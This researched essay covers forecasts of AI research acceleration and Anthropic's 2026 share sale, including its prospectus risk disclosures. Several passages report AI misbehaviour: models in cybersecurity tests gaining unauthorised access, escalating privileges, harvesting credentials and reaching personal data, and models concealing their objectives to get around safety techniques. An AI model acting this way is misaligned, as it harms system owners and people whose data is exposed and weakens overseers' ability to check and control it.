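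On November 10, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the forecasters in the update now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Another forecasting group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

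METR's report is closely connected to the AI Futures Project's update. The forecasters' main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research, and METR had published such an estimate five days earlier. Project members Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland had also commented on Cotra's essay about the report before she posted it on November 6.

The new forecasts therefore do not independently confirm METR's conclusion, and they share its uncertainty. They also depend on whether the acceleration continues. Cotra calculated that if it compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In her own model, however, it might not compound, because as discoveries get harder, AI has to help researchers more and more just to maintain the doubled pace, and even more to increase it.

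A forecast like this can be a warning or an incentive. A legislator who expects automated researchers in 2027 may act without waiting for more evidence, while an investor who expects the same may put money into AI sooner. The forecasters qualified their prediction with the possibility of a deliberate slowdown, but readers can easily repeat the date without that qualification.

### What OpenAI published

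OpenAI released its own figures on November 18 in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. It estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

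These figures support METR's general picture, since agents were doing much more research than in the spring but were still unreliable at some of it. They don't show how much faster OpenAI's models were improving, because an agent that completes twice as many tasks doesn't double the pace of research if people still have to check its work or wait for experiments.

On November 22, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which suggested that AI could conceivably bring a sudden surge of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated from this record that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. This doesn't mean that OpenAI was accelerating more than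 Anthropic, because loss and a benchmark index measure different things.

The timing alone is weak evidence that METR's report prompted OpenAI to publish, because OpenAI had reasons of its own. It had already written about research acceleration in September, when it announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern". Its chief scientist also needed the loss record for his proposal to limit the whole industry. METR's report may still have made OpenAI more willing to release the figures, or led it to release them sooner.

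OpenAI's decision also makes some of Anthropic's secrecy look less necessary. METR had seen pretraining metrics at Anthropic too, and OpenAI judged that it could publish its own without revealing too much. OpenAI may have misjudged the risk, and the two companies' data may differ in important ways. But once OpenAI released its metrics, METR could analyse them and publish the result before the end of the month, and anyone who doubted the factor of seven could repeat the calculation.

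## Anthropic's share sale: extinction warnings put to investors

While METR was studying Anthropic's internal data, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. It had warned the public in June about AI that builds better AI, and in October it had to describe the same danger to potential investors.

### "When AI builds itself"

On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Three days later, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that recursive self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called this arguably the most important development in a month when the government also restricted foreigners' access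 to Anthropic's newest models. A more suspicious writer in the Miami Herald observed that "the safety message and the growth machine run on the same calendar".

Favaro and Clark relied heavily on previously unreleased internal data from Anthropic. They were fairly open about the data's weaknesses, which are listed in the last column of the table.

| Measure | Earlier | Spring 2026 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
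| Merged code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% | Measures quantity |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much | Almost certainly overstates productivity |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% | 76% | Claude judged the results |
| Speed-up of a small model-training program | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times | Depends on how slow the starting code is |
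| Claude's next research step better than a person's | 51% (November 2025) | 64% | Only covers moments when the person went wrong |

The last measure comes closest to testing research judgement, which Favaro and Clark considered the main thing people still did better. They selected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. They repeated this with 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

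In another test, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

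Favaro and Clark thought the world was probably heading for a future in which AI does most of the work of building AI while people still choose the direction. They also considered full recursive self-improvement possible, and were least certain how anyone would control such systems. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It did not offer to stop alone, because that would mostly change who was in the lead. Fortune (2026) said the company urged an industry-wide pause, but Favaro and Clark only wanted the world to have the option of pausing. They promised research on how to verify that everyone had stopped.

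The warning is much harder to separate from the advertisement here than in the Mythos Preview announcement, where Anthropic could have left out the comparison with other models' benchmark scores. Anthropic sells Claude to companies that want software written, and its own engineers use it heavily, so the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is also a case study of the product. US law limits how far a company may promote its shares while an offering is pending, but lets it keep publishing ordinary factual information about its business. Favaro and Clark did not mention the share sale, but they gave prospective buyers a detailed account of how well Claude worked.

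But Favaro and Clark also quoted employees whose comments an advertisement would probably have left out. One felt on good days that "nothing I do matters", and another missed the small favours colleagues used to do for each other.

### A resignation before the sale

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in the second week of September, about ten weeks before its shares began trading. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had previously worked, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and gambling with people's lives. He had joined Anthropic that year because of its reputation for safety. The State of AI, a website about the industry, reports that he considered the safety work there sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving ahead.

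Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon's comments. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He said that the risk from current models was low and that his concern was superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Anthropic defended itself by pointing to its safeguards.

These statements seem unlikely to have been part of a sales campaign. They contained no benchmark scores, and one accused the company of behaving irresponsibly. City AM presented the warning as a problem for the share sale. Coxon and Hubinger could still have unintentionally helped to sell shares if investors took their fear as a sign of how good the next models would be.

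Dario Amodei's own warnings that month are easier to question. He said that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). He also called for the whole industry to slow down. An offer to slow down if everyone else does commits Anthropic to nothing until the others agree, and an agreed pause could protect the companies already in front. But investors were about to value Anthropic largely on its expected growth, so a chief executive who cared only about the share price had little reason to suggest slower growth.

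### What the law required

Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (September 2026) raised the question of how Anthropic's lawyers would turn "we might cause the end of civilization" into a risk factor. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must describe the main risks of the investment. If it leaves out an important one, investors who lose money can sue.

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26. Ortutay reported that 93 of its 335 pages dealt with risks. SpaceX's prospectus had 38 such pages out of more than 250. But many of Anthropic's pages covered ordinary problems, such as losing key staff, depending on a few large customers, or failing to get enough computing power, so the page count is weak evidence of how seriously the company took the risk of extinction.

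The State of AI contrasted this document with Anthropic's earlier warnings. It argued that talking about existential risk had, for five years, put Anthropic at little risk and helped to distinguish its brand, whereas a risk factor is a statement to investors for which the company is legally liable. That liability is a good reason to treat the prospectus as more than a slogan, but a weaker reason to think that Anthropic's managers consider extinction likely. A company is in much more legal danger if it omits a risk than if it lists one that never happens, so a cautious lawyer would include extinction even if it seemed very unlikely.

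The prospectus also describes specific incidents. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that four of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, then gathered more credentials, altered the system's settings and got into someone's personal data. Anthropic saw no sign that the models had aims beyond the tasks it had given them. These accounts are better evidence than the prospectus's general warnings because investors or regulators could later show them to be false, and because they do not make the product look good.

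### Whether the prospectus played the danger down

Reporters thought the warnings extraordinary. Mills called them the wildest risk factors in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He complained that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and tried to sound as much as possible like a normal company. ("S-1" is the SEC's name for the form.)

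He is right about the grammar of Anthropic's warning to investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if such systems were "weaponized, or allowed to operate with a high degree of autonomy". The passive wording omits who would allow it, although Anthropic is one of the few companies that decide how much autonomy the most capable systems get.

He is also right that Anthropic's staff speak more strongly elsewhere. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. An investor who read only that AI "could" pose existential risks would not guess that the chief executive's estimate was so high. Anthropic did acknowledge that people "within our organization" shared the concern.

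The charge is less fair on alignment. According to Nolan, Anthropic disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, such as by concealing their objectives, and that this might reduce its ability to measure their alignment. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. A company trying to sound normal could have described these problems much more vaguely.

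Mowshowitz and the reporters differ mainly because they compare the warnings with different things. The warnings are extreme compared with other companies' prospectuses, but mild compared with what Anthropic's own researchers say. They are mild partly because a company has to explain in a risk factor how something might hurt shareholders. So when Anthropic wrote that its models could develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, it went on to mention regulation, its reputation and its business.

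Mowshowitz's reading suggests that Anthropic made the danger less vivid in the one document designed to sell its shares. This counts against the view that fear sells Anthropic, because the company would then have had every reason to make the danger more vivid. It still made strong claims about the technology's power. Reuters, which saw a draft in September, reported that Anthropic expected AI to transform the economy more profoundly than industrialization, electricity and the internet had.

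### Automated research as a business plan

Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", and that the company says it will lose to its rivals without it. The prospectus supports at least part of this. Anthropic wrote that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", and that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models. If Anthropic needs the best models to succeed, and its models do a growing share of the work on their successors, automated research is central to its business.

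Those passages are less clear about whether the plan is *full* recursive self-improvement. In June, Favaro and Clark had used "closing the loop" to mean a future stage in which agents build and train models themselves. They thought current evidence pointed to partial automation, with people still choosing the direction. Anthropic could depend on partial automation to compete without planning to remove people altogether.

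This distinction may not matter much for the speed of the race. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before while people still directed the research. A rival that read the prospectus would learn that Anthropic considered automated research necessary to stay competitive, and might well decide that it needed automated research too.

Anthropic told investors that it planned to use Claude to speed up its own work, but warned that as it did so it might "lose visibility" into some processes, which could become hard for any group of people to understand and control. It did not propose using Claude less to avoid this. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only together with the rest of the industry.

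### The threshold in the amendments

Anthropic revised the prospectus twice before the sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions of the prospectus's paragraph about accelerating research.

On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold in its safety policy, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It also removed its statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

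Anthropic met the threshold because it expected its pace of progress to double, which counts only if further acceleration also seems likely. A single model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would also have met the threshold, but Anthropic did not think this was close. The policy allows for expectations because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished.

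Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much faster it expected research to go, or when. METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen, so investors had to take the company's word.

Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and an amendment to a very long legal document would be an odd place to seek publicity for the threshold. Anthropic more likely disclosed it because the company had to keep the prospectus accurate while people were relying on it. Five days before the amendment, METR had published evidence suggesting that the old wording was out of date. The share sale may have brought out a warning sooner than Anthropic's own safety reporting would have.

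Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to slow down. Its plans for this stage include recording all critical AI development and using AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. It also plans more ambitious security research and regular tests of its models' alignment. The policy's more demanding recommendations are for the industry as a whole, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

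### The first day of trading

On November 18 Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) cited reports that strong demand had driven the price up. The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), or about 980 million shares at that price. SpaceX had set the previous record of $75 billion in June. Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026) reported that up to a fifth of Anthropic's shares were for ordinary investors. Probably few of these investors read all 93 pages of risks.

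The next day the shares opened at $111.50, fell to about $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17, which was 17% above the offer price but 13% below the opening price. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy share index, fell 2.3% that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that American share indexes were at seven-month lows.

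Reported valuations of Anthropic differ because they count different shares. The usual figure of $1.5 trillion is based on the offer price and includes shares that Anthropic may have to issue later. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a lower figure despite using a higher share price, presumably because it leaves those shares out.

When Aschenbrenner's fund bought shares on the stock market, the money went to their previous owners. Anthropic would get the money from any new shares it issued, so its sale could speed up AI much more directly. Existing shareholders could also sell shares in the offering, but Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company receives nothing from those sales. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and had committed to spend about $800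 billion on computing power. Even if it kept the full $81 billion, that would cover only a tenth of its commitments. Anthropic made the commitments before selling any shares to the public, though it may have been counting on the sale.

Critics worry, according to Mills, that public shareholders could also push Anthropic to release models faster. These shareholders will have little formal power to do so, because the seven founders control 50.1% of the ordinary votes and a trust with no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' profits against the responsible development of AI. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Regardless of who holds the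 votes, a falling share price could also influence managers and staff who own stock.

### The argument that danger sells

Writers including Cal Newport, Michael Serazio in *Fortune* and Richard Seymour in *Jacobin* have argued that talk of danger helps AI companies sell. The argument is that a product that could end humanity must be extraordinarily powerful, and that power attracts customers and investors. They can enjoy the benefits now, while the catastrophe is uncertain and would fall on everybody. The company that gives the warning also looks more responsible than competitors that keep quiet. Ortutay partly agreed, writing that enormous risk combined with enormous potential was in some ways Anthropic's "main selling point".

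Before the sale, Gruber (2026) made a more ambitious version of the argument in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*. He thought the offering made sense only to people who believed Anthropic was about to win a race to build a godlike superintelligence. If he is right, the investment case and the extinction warning depend on the same forecast, so nobody could accept one and completely reject the other.

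Anthropic's sales suggest that investors didn't need to believe anything so dramatic. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, and Mowshowitz considered even this disappointing. At that rate it would take in about $67 billion a year, so the $1.5 trillion valuation was about 22 times its annual revenue. A price that high requires a lot more growth, but an investor could expect that from a company that sells very good software tools.

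Defenders of the warnings reply that the fear is much older than the companies. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described machines designing better machines, and added that this would be safe only if the machines were docile enough to stay under control. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were modelling a dangerous AI race in 2013, two years before OpenAI was founded and eight years before Anthropic was. This history shows that marketing departments did not invent the danger, though they may still make use of it.

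A company's motive also doesn't settle whether its warning is true. Anthropic would benefit if people believed that Claude writes over 80% of its code, and the claim may well be true. Motives do matter for claims that outsiders can't check, such as the forecast behind the November 10 amendment. Readers must rely mostly on the company's honesty for such claims, and a company about to sell $81 billion of shares has an unusually strong incentive to slant them.

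Some people have also made personal sacrifices to warn about AI's dangers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about them. Coxon left Anthropic shortly before a record share sale. Anthropic lost government business after refusing to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that the company told investors the dispute might make other customers delay or abandon purchases. This is decent evidence that Anthropic will sometimes put its principles before sales. It is less relevant to extinction warnings, which have never caused the company a comparable loss.

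Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the seven co-founders plan to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price. That implies a total holding of about $140 billion, of which they would keep $28 billion, or an average of $4 billion each. People who mainly wanted to get rich would not make that pledge, but the founders would still have a very large financial interest in the share price.

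Anthropic tells its critics that somebody will build this technology and that it matters a great deal who does. In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders wrote that they had started the company largely to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. In June, Favaro and Clark added that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it simply let the least cautious developers catch up. Before ringing the opening bell on November 19, Amodei said there was a "gigantic difference" between an AI future with little attention to safety and one obsessed with it. This defence explains why a sincere company might both warn about AI and build it, but it also gives Anthropic, and any competitor that makes the same argument, a reason to keep racing however bad the danger gets.

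### Why extinction may not lower a share price

If AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares will be worthless, but so will government bonds and cash. An investor who cares only about money therefore has no reason to let that risk affect which of them to buy. The warning can still make the shares look more attractive, because it implies that the technology is powerful.

Suppose a share will be worth $150 if AI turns out to be enormously powerful and $80 if it doesn't, and that enormously powerful AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. An investor initially thinks there is a 30% chance of enormously powerful AI. Counting only the outcomes in which humanity survives, the share is worth about $99 on average. A frightening report then persuades the investor that the chance is 50%. The investor's estimate of the risk of extinction rises from 3% to 5%, and the average value of the share rises to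 about $113.

The risk of a smaller disaster, such as an accident or a crackdown that left everyone alive but cut the share to $20, would affect the price much more. In this example, the warning would lower the share's value only if such a setback had more than about a 54% chance in a world with powerful AI. Anthropic's disclosures about hacked systems, angry regulators and uninsurable accidents should therefore worry a selfish investor more than its sentence about the risk to humanity.

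Real investors also want to stay alive, and some may refuse to finance something they think could kill them. But one person's refusal hardly changes the risk, so even a frightened investor may buy. The firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model keep racing for the same reason.

### What the evidence can show

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings, but that doesn't show that the warnings attracted them. The 17% first-day gain isn't evidence either way, since it is close to the long-run average for American share offerings. Anthropic's value had risen by more than half since May, when private investors put it at $965 billion, but the company had also released new models and greatly increased its sales in those months.

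No published event study, investor survey or experiment seems to isolate how Anthropic's warnings affected what investors were willing to pay. In a study of risk factors at ordinary companies, *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, John Campbell and colleagues (2014) found that investors take these disclosures into account, and that disclosing more risk tends to go with a lower company value. This counts somewhat against the idea that warning of danger helps sell shares. But the usual risks, such as lawsuits and debt, don't imply that a product is powerful, so AI could be an exception.

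The best experiments on how people respond to extinction warnings studied the public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, who read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made readers more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Readers remained more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

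Those results counter the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as bias and misinformation. They also suggest that such warnings make people more worried, at least shortly after they read a headline. Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether the headlines made AI seem more capable or a better investment. A reader could easily become both more worried about AI and more eager to own shares in AI companies.

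A similar experiment could test the marketing thesis. Researchers could show investors a shortened prospectus with the passages on existential risk, a passage of about the same length on a different risk, or a plain statement of the models' abilities. They could then ask the investors how capable they thought the models were and what they would pay for a share. If the existential-risk passages raised both estimates, the warnings would be helping to sell shares by making the technology look powerful. If only the plain statement of abilities did, a company would not need the warnings to sell shares, and it could drop the comparisons with rivals while still telling the public what might go wrong.

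Market prices are a poorer guide, because Anthropic rarely released one piece of news at a time. Its shares weren't trading on November 10, though Mowshowitz used prediction markets to estimate that its value fell by about 4% when it reported its third-quarter revenue. Any change in those markets after the threshold announcement couldn't be confidently attributed to it, because Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before and METR had published its assessment only five days earlier. Now that the shares trade every day, the next warning Anthropic publishes without releasing a new model at the same time will be a much better test.
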